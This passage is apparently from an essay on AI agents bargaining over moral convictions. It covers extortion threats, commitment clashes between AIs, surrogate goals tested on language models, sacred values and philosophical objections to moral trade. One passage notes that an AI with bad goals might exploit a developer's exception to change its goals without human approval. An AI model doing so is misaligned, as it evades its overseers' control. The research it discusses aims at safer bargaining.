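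People might spend a larger share of their money on moral goods as they get richer, because they run out of ordinary things to want, but the evidence so far is discouraging. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* estimates that the world's billionaires could give away about $800 billion a year without shrinking their wealth, and that they give about $50 billion, or 6 percent of that.

Dividing power among more people can even reduce funding for a shared good when private wants have a limit. Suppose there are 1,000 units of resources, and each person wants one unit for herself before she cares about anything else. A single ruler keeps one unit and spends 999 on the shared good. A hundred people with equal shares keep 100 units, which leaves 900. If people also cannot coordinate, dividing the resources among them reduces funding under a wider range of assumptions, because many people's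 private wants take more resources to satisfy than one person's.

People may also prefer to cooperate with a smaller group. In Forethought's example, a billion of the world's 10 billion people are nationalists of the same country. They value a unit of national benefit at 0.01 and a unit of the universal good at 0.0001. If all the nationalists fund their country, each gets 10 million units of value for every unit she gives up. If all 10 billion people fund the universal good, she gets only 1 million. The nationalists will therefore fund their country, even though they also care about the rest of the world. Similarly, a coalition of humans might pay for societies of happy humans even if other kinds of minds could flourish more on the same resources.

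A widely shared goal may also be bad. People might join together to punish wrongdoers far too harshly, when it would have been better for them to spend the money on themselves. They might also leave vast regions of space as nature reserves, which Forethought counts as worth nothing, though the deep ecologists Tomasik describes would presumably value them. A group with a common goal may also be easier to threaten. Forethought still expects cooperation to do more good than harm by most people's standards, because most people's values aren't directly opposed. This is less reassuring for a minority that thinks the majority's favourite project is a terrible mistake, especially if the minority's taxes help pay for it.

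## Threats and unequal power

People who care deeply about one thing are easy to threaten. Forethought gives the example of Bob, who cares a lot about the mistreatment of animals, and Alice, who doesn't. Alice threatens to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her resources, which she will spend on things he considers worthless.

Alice's proposal to Bob somewhat resembles Victoria's deal with Paul, in which Victoria pays and animals benefit. But Paul was making an offer, because he would have eaten meat all year if he had never met Victoria. Nobody would have mistreated the animals if Bob had never met Alice. Her proposal is a threat because Bob either loses resources or sees the animals suffer, and he thinks both outcomes are worse than if he had never met her.

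An agent that measures gains only against what happens without an agreement will miss this difference. Suppose Bob's situation is worth 10 to him if Alice never appears, 2 if she carries out her threat, and 7 if he gives in. Giving in leaves him 5 better off than if she carries out the threat, but 3 worse off than if she had never appeared. The Nash bargaining solution has the same weakness, because the more harm Alice can do if the talks fail, the more she gets. Bob's agent also can't look for trades without telling strangers what he cares about, which is what Alice needs to know to threaten him.

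Some cases are hard to classify. For example, a neighbour who announced plans to add a second storey may have done so only to get someone to pay him to drop them.

### Why rare threats matter

Even if people carry out very few threats, the damage could be enormous. Suppose, for illustration, that one unit of resources can do either 1 unit of good or 100 units of harm. If people spend 99 of every 100 units of resources on good things and 1 on carrying out threats, they produce 99 units of good and 100 of harm.

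Harm could outweigh good like this because suffering matters more than happiness, as some moral views hold, or because terrible things take fewer resources to produce than wonderful ones. People with strong scruples could also lose most of their resources without anyone carrying out a threat, since they would give in to other people's demands and make none themselves. Forethought admits that it hasn't studied threats in depth. Researchers have written little about them publicly, partly because they worry that spreading the ideas could make threats more likely.

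The damage also depends on how a moral view adds things up. Some views cap value, so that beyond some point more good things add nothing. Suppose the cap is 100, and the future contains 1,000 units of good and 200 of bad. If the cap applies to the net total of 800, the future still scores the full 100. If the cap applies to the good alone, before the bad is subtracted, the future scores 0 when the bad is also capped at 100, and −100 when the bad has no limit.

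Forethought considers what trade could achieve if carrying out threats used a small but meaningful share of resources. In the table, a "mostly great" future achieves most of its possible value.

| How the view counts value | Would the future be mostly great? |
| --- | --- |
| Ceiling, bad subtracted first, bad doesn't weigh heavily | Likely |
| Ceiling, bad subtracted first, bad weighs heavily | Unlikely |
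| Ceiling on the good, bad counted separately | Unlikely, and probably worse than nothing if the bad has no limit |
| No ceiling, bad doesn't weigh heavily | Uncertain |
| No ceiling, bad weighs heavily | Unlikely |

If nobody carried out threats, trade would probably produce a mostly great future on all views that put a ceiling on value. Trade between linear views would still be difficult, because a hybrid outcome is rarely good on more than one of them. Forethought concludes that preventing threats is worth a lot of effort, even if it means sacrificing other goals.

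### Commitments that collide

Alice gains nothing by hurting the animals once Bob has refused to pay, so he might not believe her threat. An AI agent could make such a threat more believable by handing the decision to a successor program whose instructions Bob's agent can inspect. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing conflict between AI systems, points out in a 2026 research agenda that the ability to make such commitments could also help AIs cooperate. In a prisoner's dilemma, each AI could commit to cooperating only if the other had made the same commitment.

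But AIs could also make commitments that clash. Suppose two AIs each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of some resource before either can check what the other has done. By the time they find out, neither can back down. Each could have added a clause to lower its demand if the two clashed, but the other could then exploit the clause by demanding more.

Anthony DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) splits this kind of contest into two phases. In the first, neither side knows which program the other has committed to, and the agents decide what to commit to, when, and what to learn about each other first. In the second, the programs report their demands and what they will do if the talks fail. For example, a program might demand everything if it can prove that the other side would accept, and otherwise insist on at least half and fight if the two sides disagree. Two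 copies of this program could split the resource equally, but if one of them faced a program that insisted on 70 percent, they would fight.

Knowing what the other side has done can be a disadvantage. If Alice expects Bob's agent to see her commitment and adapt to it, she has a reason to commit early to a high demand. Bob's agent could block itself from learning about her commitments and tell her so. She would then have less reason to rush, but if she also blocked herself from learning about its commitments, they could easily make incompatible demands.

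Bob's agent could also adopt a policy of never giving in, which would make it pointless to threaten him. In a comment exchange about the Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda, one participant objected that Alice might have committed to her threat earlier, when she expected Bob to have a different policy. If he then refused to give in, she would carry it out and the animals would suffer.

As Forethought points out, some deals that benefit both sides are possible only while both are uncertain. Agents that put off all commitments until they know more, in order to be safer, would miss these deals. For example, Tomasik's deep ecologists and animal welfarists would both gain by agreeing to share the future before they know who will win the race, because the winner would have little reason to share afterward.

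DiGiovanni's model leaves out reputation, because only two agents interact at a time. It also assumes that every commitment is fully believable and that neither side has private information. Reputation could matter a good deal for threats, since an agent that gives in to one threat may receive more from others who learn that it gave in.

### Redirecting a threat

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Alice wants Bob's business out of the local market. She tells his AI agent that she will spend $100 on advertisements attacking him unless he leaves. Bob may not be able to stop such threats, but he could try to make them less harmful.

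Suppose Bob has told his agent to care about Alice burning $100 as much as about her spending $100 on those ads. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead. The agent is just as likely to give in, and carrying out the threat costs her the same $100. But if the agent refuses, she burns her money and Bob's business is unharmed. If the agent refuses three times in ten and the ads would cost Bob $1,000, the instruction saves him $300 per threat on average, and Alice does no worse.

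Preventing the burning is a surrogate goal, which Bob gives his agent only to draw threats away from what he really cares about. Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* calls such a goal a "honeypot". If the agent cares equally about both threats, Alice has no particular reason to switch to threatening the burning, so Bob might make the agent care slightly more about it.

Bob could protect animals in the same way, by having his agent take the burning of money as seriously as cruelty to animals. An extortionist could then threaten to burn money instead, and no animals would suffer if the agent refused to pay. But this surrogate goal wouldn't protect Bob against successful extortion, because he would still lose whatever the agent handed over when it gave in.

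Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could behave this way. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant owner unless he buys a listing in its directory. Simply instructing the models to adopt the surrogate goal worked poorly, but a three-step method worked much better. The model first checked whether the scenario contained a threat to burn money, then rewrote any such threat as an ordinary one, then responded to the rewritten scenario in a fresh context that didn't mention surrogate goals. Training a model on examples worked about as well but had more side effects on its behaviour in other situations.

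The models tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are old now. In early tests, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones, and the researchers had to adjust the models' instructions to stop this. The tests were also simple, because the models could only give in or refuse. A real agent might respond to hostile ads by running ads of its own, and it isn't clear what the equivalent response to burning money would be.

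### Making a clash less costly

A surrogate goal is one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change to how the parties bargain that leaves none of them worse off than they would have been without it, however they would have bargained. They can accept the change without agreeing on what is fair or who would have won.

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) illustrates this with a version of the game of chicken. Each party can push or yield. Each does best if it pushes while the other yields, but both do very badly if they both push. Each cell of the table gives the first party's score, then the second's.

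| What they do | Original scores | New scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both push | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| The first pushes and the second yields | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| The first yields and the second pushes | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both yield | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each new score is half the old one plus 2.5. Because all the scores change by the same rule, neither party has more or less reason to push than before. They should therefore play the same way, and both do at least as well. If they made a clash completely harmless, both would be tempted to push.

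They get the higher scores by using an option that the second party would never choose on her own. She can concede completely, which is worth 8 to the first party and nothing to her. If he commits to paying her afterwards, they have 8 to share, while none of the original outcomes gave them more than 6 in total.

The Center on Long-Term Risk describes two AIs bargaining over the values of a powerful successor. One demands a 50 percent share. The other demands 80 percent and will set off a doomsday device if refused. Each could add a clause committing it to fight for control without the device if the other has a similar clause and they still can't agree. They would make the same demands, but failure to agree would be less catastrophic. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) calls this type of arrangement renegotiation.

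In *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton argue that agents that can see enough of each other's reasoning would each plausibly want to use renegotiation. With the right clauses, neither would end up worse off than if it had accepted all of the other's demands.

This result depends on what the agents believe about others who refuse to join. An AI may also demand more if a clash would do less harm. Each side could agree to join on the condition that the other keeps its demands the same, but it would then have to check what the other would have demanded without the arrangement, which may be hard.

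The parties may also disagree about which improvement to adopt. Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated random games and found that safe improvements were much more common when the parties could pay each other. But payments also tended to make it harder to choose among the improvements, because they could shift gains from one party to the other. Private information causes further trouble, as Baumann points out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*. If Bob doesn't know how much Alice would enjoy seeing the ads run, he may choose a surrogate that doesn't tempt her.

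Developers could also rule out such arrangements by accident. They might forbid an AI to change its goals without human approval, which seems sensible. If a war then killed everyone who could approve a change, the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests an exception for this case. A developer would have to word the exception very carefully, since an AI with bad goals might use it as an excuse to change them.

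### Who starts with the rights

A bargain can be very unequal without threats. Ana got more than Ben when she was likely to win both policies anyway, and the law can give one side a similar advantage. Krier asks whether people should start with a right to make noise or a right to quiet. Agents could bargain from either starting point, but whoever holds the right gets paid for giving it up. Victoria pays Paul because the law allows him to eat meat. If the law gave vegetarians a veto over meat-eating, he would have to pay her for permission, and she might refuse.

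Even if bargaining were easy, who holds what at the start would still matter, because people often demand far more to give something up than they would have paid to get it. Economists call this the endowment effect. Krier leaves open whether agents should correct for it or represent their principals as they are.

Wealth affects prices too. In Krier's example, a poor farmer sells a rich factory the right to pollute, and accepts very little because he needs the money now. Suppose a retired banker lives on the same river and minds the pollution just as much. The farmer would accept $500, but the banker would want at least $50,000. Their agents report both prices accurately, and the factory pollutes the farmer's stretch. The farmer prefers this to having no deal, but only because he would otherwise be short of money.

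Moral convictions have the same problem. If Victoria earned a tenth as much, 1 percent of her income would do a tenth as much for the poor, and Paul would probably turn her down, even though she would care about animals just as much.

People with no resources can't buy concessions. Forethought imagines a minority that cares about the welfare of digital beings, while most people care very little. If treating these beings well costs little, the minority can pay the majority to do it, but only if the minority has resources to offer. If a few people hold all the power, only their moral views enter the bargaining, and the correct view is less likely to be among them. Forethought would like even a small share of resources to go to views that are easy to satisfy, because that could be enough to satisfy many of them almost completely.

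People with nothing to trade may also turn to threats or force. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* quotes the law professor Peter Salib on powerless agents, whether marginalised people or AI systems under human control: "If you have no cooperative options, it just leaves the uncooperative one."

### Agents for everyone, votes and legal limits

Krier would have the public pay for agents for people who can't afford them. Governments could give people "agent vouchers", modelled on Sweden's school vouchers, to spend on help with things like voting and healthcare, but not on disputes about parking or lawn ornaments. Alternatively, everyone could get the same basic allowance of computing power to use as they liked, so the government wouldn't have to decide which uses were essential.

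Either scheme would help the farmer understand the factory's offer and perhaps get a better one, but he would still need the money this month. Joining with his neighbours might help more. Krier imagines 10,000 residents whose agents form a coalition almost instantly and name a single price for accepting a factory's emissions.

The same ability could let small groups block projects that would benefit many others. Krier admits that agents could enable "digital NIMBYism at unprecedented scale". One of his remedies is to make people regularly pay a percentage of the price they name, so that exaggerating becomes expensive. This would also penalise sincere people who are poor. At 2 percent a year, someone whose honest price for giving up a clean river was $50,000 would owe $1,000 each year. The banker could easily pay that, but the farmer might have to name a price lower than he would honestly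 accept.

Krier would settle some questions by equal votes, including who starts with which rights. He would begin with the rights that courts have developed over centuries and let democratic governments change them, though he thinks these governments have become slow and captured by special interests. Equal votes would stop the banker from outbidding the farmer, but they give no extra weight to a minority that cares far more than the majority does. Somebody also has to decide which questions go to a vote and which go to the market. This decision could largely determine who gets their way, because the rich will often prefer the market and people with popular views will prefer a vote.

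Under the legal limits Krier sets, agents couldn't help with fraud or violence, and the state would forbid risks too catastrophic to put a price on, such as man-made pandemics. The law could also forbid extortion, but it would have to distinguish threats from offers. If Alice threatened to torture dogs, a court could probably stop her. If she said she would open a legal factory farm unless Bob paid her, she could claim she was only offering to give up a business opportunity.

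Forethought doubts that everyone would agree to a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or that such a system would be stable. Anyone who could profit from making threats would presumably want compensation for giving up that option.

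## Values that people refuse to trade

Everyone in the examples so far has had a price. Paul would give up meat for $300, and the farmer would put up with pollution for $500. But Victoria might refuse to eat meat on any terms, and most people wouldn't sell a child for any sum. Psychologists call values that people refuse to trade "sacred" or "protected", whether or not the values are religious.

*The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) defines a sacred value as one that a moral community treats as having "infinite or transcendental significance" and so refuses to compare with ordinary goods or exchange for them. The definition concerns what people profess, and they may behave differently.

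Paying someone to clean your house is a routine trade-off, since money and clean floors are both ordinary goods. Selling your vote is a taboo trade-off, because it exchanges something sacred for something ordinary. When a hospital has one liver and two dying children, its director faces a tragic trade-off, because both lives are sacred.

Fiske and Tetlock, in *Taboo Trade-offs*, note that people find some trade-offs offensive as well as confusing. They think people object when somebody brings market prices into a part of life that runs on other rules, such as one person, one vote. Friendship is another example, since seriously working out what a friend is worth in dollars undermines the friendship. The court that protected vote swapping, but only without payment, made a similar distinction.

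### Outrage at merely considering it

In the early 1990s, Tetlock and colleagues recruited 127 students from campus political groups, ranging from libertarians to Marxists. The students judged five routine trades, such as buying food or hiring a lawyer, and nine taboo ones, including the sale of organs, votes and adoption rights. On a seven-point scale, their outrage averaged 4.48 for the taboo trades and 2.68 for the routine ones. The taboo trades hardly bothered the libertarians, while the socialists disliked even some of the routine ones. An agent therefore has to find out what its own principal holds sacred rather than rely on a standard list.

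In a second experiment, 228 people read about Robert, who manages a hospital's resources. In some versions, he could spend $1 million on a transplant to save five-year-old Johnny, or keep the money for things like equipment and doctors' salaries. In others, he had one liver and had to choose between Johnny and another boy. Depending on the version, he decided quickly or after a great deal of thought. The table shows participants' average outrage on a scale from 1 to 7.

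| What Robert did | Decided quickly | Decided slowly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spent the $1 million to save Johnny | 1.51 | 3.43 |
| Kept the $1 million for the hospital | 5.14 | 5.71 |
| Saved one of the two boys | 4.37 | 3.18 |

Readers thought better of Robert for taking his time when he had to choose between two children, but worse of him for it when he was weighing a child against money, even if he then saved the child.

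Victoria's agent acts similarly to Robert if it calculates how much money would get her to eat meat. Even if it turns down every offer, she may be angry that it made the calculation.

She may also not care. The readers were judging a man, and people might not hold a calculation against software. An agent also decides in seconds, so it can't agonise as Robert did. But a value model can leave a written record. If Victoria found the entry "eat meat for one year: $41,000" in hers, she would probably feel insulted, and she might wonder who else had seen it.

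The agent could cause offence earlier, when it interviews Victoria. *What's bad is easy*, a paper on taboo values, notes that people typically treat a trade-off as taboo when someone asks them to express a value in an unfamiliar measure such as dollars. It would be better to ask her only whether there is anything she would never do, whatever the offer. An agent that never estimates a price also can't leak one to the other side. But anyone with access to a good enough value model could work out a price by asking it about one offer after another, so the service would have to block those questions too.

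### Settlers, students and refugees

Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, studied people with more at stake than the students who judged organ sales. They put hypothetical peace deals to 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students. All of them opposed the compromises in these deals, but some also said that no benefit to their people, however great, could justify one. These "moral absolutists", as the researchers call them, made up 46 percent of the settlers, 54 percent of the students and around 80 percent of the refugees.

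Each participant saw one of three versions of a deal, chosen at random. In the first version of one deal shown to settlers, Israel would give up 99 percent of the West Bank, there would be two states, and Israel would take in no refugees. The second version added $1 billion a year from the United States for 100 years. In the third, instead of the money, the Palestinians would give up their claim to a right of return, which is sacred to them. This concession gave the settlers nothing material, because the deal already kept the refugees out of Israel.

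A material benefit reduced anger and support for violent opposition among people who weren't absolutists, as an economist would expect, but increased both among absolutists. Among absolutists, the symbolic concession cut by three quarters the odds that a settler would strongly support a violent response, and roughly halved the odds that a Palestinian student would report intense anger and disgust. It didn't make people more confident that the deal would work, so they don't seem to have been reacting to better prospects for peace.

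These results matter for moral trade because an agent that meets resistance will naturally raise its offer, and with an absolutist, each raise could make a deal less likely.

The deals were imaginary, though, and being less angry about a deal is very different from accepting it. The evidence that symbolic concessions lowered settlers' average support for violence was also weaker than most of the other results. In its favour, the study questioned people living through the conflict. Atran and Axelrod, in *Reframing Sacred Values*, contrast such random surveys with earlier research that relied on American college students. A New York Times article by Atran and Ginges (2009) describes surveys of nearly 4,000 Palestinians and Israelis between 2004 and 2008, using the same three kinds of offer. Those surveys presumably include the ones in the 2007 paper, and the same researchers ran them, so they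 aren't an independent replication.

### How firm the refusals are

People sometimes stop treating a value as absolute once they think about it. Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, asked 50 students about 13 actions, such as cutting down an old-growth forest or buying clothes made by children. On average, the students said that 57 percent of the actions were unacceptable no matter how great the benefits. An interviewer then asked them to try to think of a benefit that would justify each one. The students then changed about a tenth of their absolute answers.

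In later experiments, Baron and Leshner found that people were less absolute in refusing trades when the harm was smaller or less likely. Someone who says she would never trade a life for money may still accept the small risk of being killed crossing a busy road to collect a large cheque.

Wording matters too. *Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003) reports that people often go along with a taboo trade-off when somebody presents it as a routine or tragic one. Robert's critics might have been kinder if they had heard that the $1 million would save other children. *Unthinkable and Tragic* (Dolan, 2013) argues that something similar can happen in war, where leaders may stop feeling bound by a taboo on a weapon when it conflicts with another norm. Its example is General George Marshall's proposal to use chemical weapons.

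In *The price of your soul*, Berns, Bell and colleagues (2012) used real money to test which beliefs and preferences people would refuse to sell. They had 43 people choose between paired statements on subjects from Coke versus Pepsi to belief in God. Participants could then sell any answer by signing a document that stated the opposite. For each answer, they named a price between $1 and $100 or declined to sell, and a roll of the dice decided which sales went through.

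On average, people put 59 percent of their answers up for sale. They sold more often than they had said they would when the question was hypothetical, but this doesn't show that they had overstated their principles. The hypothetical question about God, for example, was whether they would disavow their belief for the rest of their lives, which is a much bigger commitment than signing a piece of paper.

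When 28 of the participants chose again 6 to 14 months later, they gave the same answer on 96 percent of the items where they had refused to sell their answer. They also explained most of these choices, but few of their other choices, in terms of right and wrong. So a value that someone won't sell for $100 may well last a year, though we can't tell from the experiment what that person would do for $100,000.

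The evidence is less clear on how far other people's opinions can change sacred values. Sheikh, Ginges and Atran found in *Sacred values in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict* that Palestinians who held sacred values were less open to social influence. *Neuroimaging 'will to fight' for sacred values* describes a small experiment with supporters of an Al Qaeda associate. When participants learned that their peers were less willing to fight and die for a value, they became less willing too, with no detectable difference in this effect between sacred and other values. But learning this outraged them more when the value was sacred.

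### Absolute priorities in a bargain

Suppose Ana ranks the first policy above everything else. She still wants the second policy, but even being certain to get it wouldn't make up for the slightest drop in the first policy's chances. Economists call this a lexicographic ranking, because dictionaries order words the same way, comparing second letters only when the first letters match. Ordinary scores can't represent this ranking, because however many points the first policy gets, a small enough change in its chances will be worth less than the second policy.

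Ana can still accept the simple swap, which gives her the first policy for certain and Ben the second. But because a coin flip settles each policy without a deal, Ben can instead offer to raise her chance of winning the first from 50 to 51 percent if she gives up the second entirely. She prefers this to the coin flips because it improves her chance of winning the first policy. Ben then expects 0.49 × 2 + 8 = 8.98, compared with 8 from the swap and 5 without a deal. If Ana had still valued the policies at 8 and 2, this deal would have been worth only 4.08 to her, and she would have preferred the coin flips.

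Ana would much rather have the swap, and she may be able to hold out for it. The Nash bargaining solution would select the swap even if her agent replaced her absolute priority with an enormous number of points for the first policy. But she has a problem if Ben makes a final offer and she believes him, because refusing would lose her one percentage point on the only thing that really counts to her.

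Someone with an absolute priority gives up even more when the cause has no end point. If Victoria ranked the welfare of hens above everything else, she would hand over her whole income to get one more hen out of its cage, and would have nothing left for the next one. Hardly anyone lives like this, and as Baron and Leshner point out, people can't spend all their resources on any one thing.

Victoria's refusal to eat meat is probably better understood as a limit on what she will do. She won't cross it for any payment, but it doesn't oblige her to give up everything else for a tiny gain to the cause. This fits Baron and Leshner's description of people who won't buy shares in a company that destroys forests, even if somebody else will buy them instead. It also fits what Ord says about moral views with side constraints, which forbid certain acts whatever the results. A trade can't require a forbidden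 act, but none of Ord's main examples does. Victoria can still bargain with Paul over his diet without eating meat herself.

A limit can also be too strict. If Ana accepted no risk to the first policy, her agent could sign almost no agreements, because any of them might go wrong. People seem to tolerate the risk of a violation when it is small enough, so the agent could ask her in advance which risks she is willing to ignore.

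Now suppose Ana and Ben both rank the first policy above everything else and want opposite outcomes on it. Whatever improves her chances worsens his, and no concession on the second policy can make up for that. They could leave the first policy to the coin and make a deal about a second and a third, but only if neither of them considered any deal with the other side a betrayal.

Absolute values also cause trouble for a service that adds up many people's scores. Baron and Leshner note that if one person gives a forest infinite value, the average is infinite whatever everyone else says. If another person gives infinite value to something that conflicts with the forest, the service can't use the sums to choose between them. Very strong but finite values cause a milder version of this problem that Moore and colleagues call fanaticism, where adding up scores favours small groups with extreme opinions.

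### What the agent could offer instead

An agent could keep its principal's limits separate from her exchange rates and turn down any offer that crosses a limit, without making a counter-offer. But she would then never hear about an offer that might have changed her mind, and some of Baron and Leshner's students did change theirs. She could decide at the start whether to hear about such offers, and reconsider her limits whenever she likes.

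If agents always respect limits, people have a reason to invent them. Baron and Leshner say that negotiators often profess absolute values as a ploy, though many people are sincere. Declaring everything sacred would be a mistake, since Ana would then be left with the coin flips. But one well-chosen limit could help. If Paul claimed that his mother's Sunday roast was sacred, Victoria might let him keep it and still pay the full $400.

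Suppose a conservation group wants a village to stop lighting ceremonial fires on a hill where rare birds nest, and the villagers consider the hill holy. If Ginges and colleagues are right, offering the villagers $50,000 could easily make matters worse. The group's agent might do better to offer to give up something the group holds sacred, such as its claim to decide what happens on the hill.

Pure moral trades may have an advantage here, because both sides can say that they gave way for something that matters morally. An agent could make a cash offer sound more like a moral trade by explaining what good the money would do. That seems fair if the $50,000 really will pay for the village clinic. If the villagers can spend the money on anything, the agent is only using wording to trick them into agreeing.

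The group could also recognise that the villagers looked after the hill for centuries before any biologist arrived, and apologise for having called the ceremony vandalism. This would take no money, but people may still refuse to do it. In one of the deals that Ginges and colleagues put to Palestinian students, the taboo concession was to recognise the historic right of the Jewish people to Israel. An agent should always ask its principal before offering recognition, because it might be the one thing she would never concede.

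An apology also has to come from the right person. A letter from an agent would prove very little, so someone from the group would probably have to climb the hill and apologize to the villagers.

Agents could be more useful in settling who speaks first. Ginges and colleagues quote a Hamas spokesman who said in 2006 that talks about the right of return could follow an Israeli apology for 1948, and a retired Israeli general who said that Israel could deal with Hamas once it recognised Israel's right to exist as a Jewish state. Since each wanted the other side to speak first, a mediator could hold both statements and publish them simultaneously, much as an escrow service holds and releases payments. It would still be hard to keep an apology exchanged this way from sounding bought.

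The special currency that Ord imagines might also help. He suggests in a footnote that people might feel less uneasy about exchanging sacred things for ordinary ones if the currency bought only moral services. Victoria could not spend her credits on a bicycle, for example. Ord says this would have some drawbacks, and one is easy to foresee. If a $10 donation earned one credit, everyone would soon know what a credit was worth in dollars, and a price of 5,000 credits for the hill would look much like $50,000. The currency might work better for people who feel slightly uncomfortable about money than for absolutists, who would object to any price.

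### How language models handle such values

An agent has to recognise a sacred value before it can respect it. *The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models know about cultural taboos and whether they respect them when a seemingly harmless question involves one. The models, which included GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, often failed to apply taboos that they knew. An agent with this weakness could list the villagers' beliefs correctly and still propose a visitor centre on top of the hill. These models aren't the latest, but the result is a good reason to check every proposed deal against the principal's limits in a separate step.

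Models can also be too rigid. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, they often did not let other facts about a patient, such as having dependent children, make up for a record of serious crimes, even when people were willing to. The paper also notes that philosophers have long criticised such strict priorities because they never let a gain in one value make up for a loss in another. An agent this rigid would turn down deals its principal would gladly accept.

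Someone also needs to check that a model's priorities are consistent. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) describes a test that pairs each of seven moral principles with every other. The test presents each of the 21 pairs at six levels of severity, making 126 comparisons, and checks whether the model's choices fit any ranking. Suppose an agent put loyalty above fairness, fairness above care, and care above loyalty. An opponent could repeatedly offer it the value it preferred to the one it had, charging a little for each exchange, until it was back where it started with less money.

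An agent that ranks values consistently may still rank them differently from its principal. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) compares models' judgments of 116 short moral stories with those of a representative sample of Americans. Most models gave more weight to care and fairness than the Americans did, and less to authority, loyalty and sanctity. Within each company's range, the larger and more capable models were further from the human answers. Someone whose firmest convictions concern her faith or her country should therefore write down her limits herself, because her agent may not recognize how much they matter to her.

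## Objections to bargaining over moral convictions

If a principal refuses to trade some value, her agent can record the refusal without asking whether she is right to refuse. Among philosophers who do ask, some argue that certain deals are wrong even when both sides want them, and a few doubt that people should bargain over moral convictions at all.

### Doing wrong to prevent something worse

Williams (1973), in *Utilitarianism: For and Against*, imagines a chemist called George who badly needs work and opposes chemical and biological weapons. He can have a job at a laboratory that researches them. If he turns it down, it will go to someone who will pursue the research with more zeal. In a second case, a traveller called Jim comes across soldiers who are about to shoot twenty villagers. Their captain offers to let nineteen go if Jim shoots the other one.

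A utilitarian would say that both men should obviously accept. Williams thinks this leaves out the special responsibility each of us has for what we ourselves do. If Jim refuses, the soldiers will kill twenty people, but the killing will be their act, done for their reasons. People also build their lives around commitments. To expect someone to drop one whenever other people's plans change which action would have the best results is, Williams writes, "an attack on his integrity".

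Bernard Williams accepts that it may sometimes be right to do wrong to prevent something worse. He thinks George should refuse, but that the utilitarian is probably right about Jim. He objects to treating a conviction as one more disadvantage to be weighed. George's horror of the weapons expresses his judgement that the work is wrong, so it isn't just an unpleasant feeling to weigh against a salary. An agent would make the same mistake if its model of George's values treated this horror as something to trade off against other benefits.

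Ord replies that many trades require no forbidden act. This is true of Victoria and Paul's trade, and of Rebecca and Christopher's donation swap unless one of them feels bound to keep supporting their cause. But it isn't true of every vote trade. Suppose a senator gets her favourite policy by voting for a bill she considers unjust. If she casts the deciding vote, she is in a worse position than George, because the bill would fail without her.

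Ord even suggests that moral constraints could encourage trade. Someone might think that she must not lie, even to prevent suffering, but may persuade somebody else to do so. This works only if her objection to lying is very narrow. *On complicity and compromise* (Lepora and Goodin 2017) defines complicity as a secondary contribution to someone else's wrong. People who commit a wrong together are more than complicit, because each is fully responsible for it. A woman who plans a lie with a stranger and pays him to tell it looks more like a partner in the lie than a bystander.

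The degree of complicity depends partly on how close, reversible and frequent the contribution is. Complicity can also be justified. A review of *On Complicity and Compromise*, by Chiara Lepora and Robert E. Goodin, gives the example of Oskar Schindler, who contributed to the Nazi war effort while protecting Jews from the Holocaust. For AI agents, frequency may matter most. If Victoria pays one man to give up meat and he spends the money on a hunting trip, she has contributed very little to the hunting, but a foundation whose agent makes 50,000 such payments without asking what they fund has contributed much more.

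The worry about integrity also becomes more pressing when agents make bargaining easy. Williams complained that a utilitarian's decisions depend on whatever projects other people happen to have. Few people live like that now, partly because they receive so few offers. Once agents can find partners anywhere, there may be a standing offer for Victoria to give up each thing she enjoys. For example, a stranger might offer to skip meat for a month if she skips a concert and donates the price of the ticket. If she goes anyway, her agent can tell her how many chickens she would have spared by accepting.

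She could answer that the stranger chose to eat the chickens. She could also tell her agent to commit no more than a fixed share of her time and income to deals. That would keep the rest of her life out of the bargaining, though a strict utilitarian would ask what justified the limit.

### Good deeds done for a deal

Immanuel Kant thought that a shopkeeper's honesty has no moral worth if he charges everyone a fair price only because it is good for business. The same applies to a stranger who gives up meat because Victoria pays him. He helps hens, but not out of compassion. Paul, however, gives up meat so that Victoria's money will go to the poor, which is a moral motive, though it has nothing to do with animals.

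Ord has several answers for cases like the stranger's. Victoria's act of persuading him may have moral value even if his own act has none. It would also be puzzling if a moral theory implied that a world in which people in need got help was no better. And societies already give people selfish reasons to behave well, for instance by threatening murderers with prison. These answers show that the result Victoria wanted is worth having, even if the stranger deserves no credit for it.

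Ord's suggestion that a deal could make people more compassionate through habit draws on Aristotle, who used the same idea to defend moral education and some coercion by the state. But payment could also teach a worse habit. When some Israeli day-care centres began fining parents who collected their children late, late pickups roughly doubled and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. The parents seem to have started treating lateness as a service they could buy. Someone who gets used to taking money for sparing animals may likewise expect it every time.

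Habits also need practice. If Paul's agent orders all his meals, he may go a year without choosing lentils over lamb himself. Deals that only move money from one charity to another give people even less practice.

### Rotten compromises

In *Indecent Compromise, Decent Peace*, Margalit (2006) argues that some agreements are wrong even for the sake of peace. He calls a compromise rotten if it establishes or maintains a political order based on systematic cruelty and humiliation. Humiliation here means treating human beings as if they weren't human. The people who suffer it usually have no part in the agreement.

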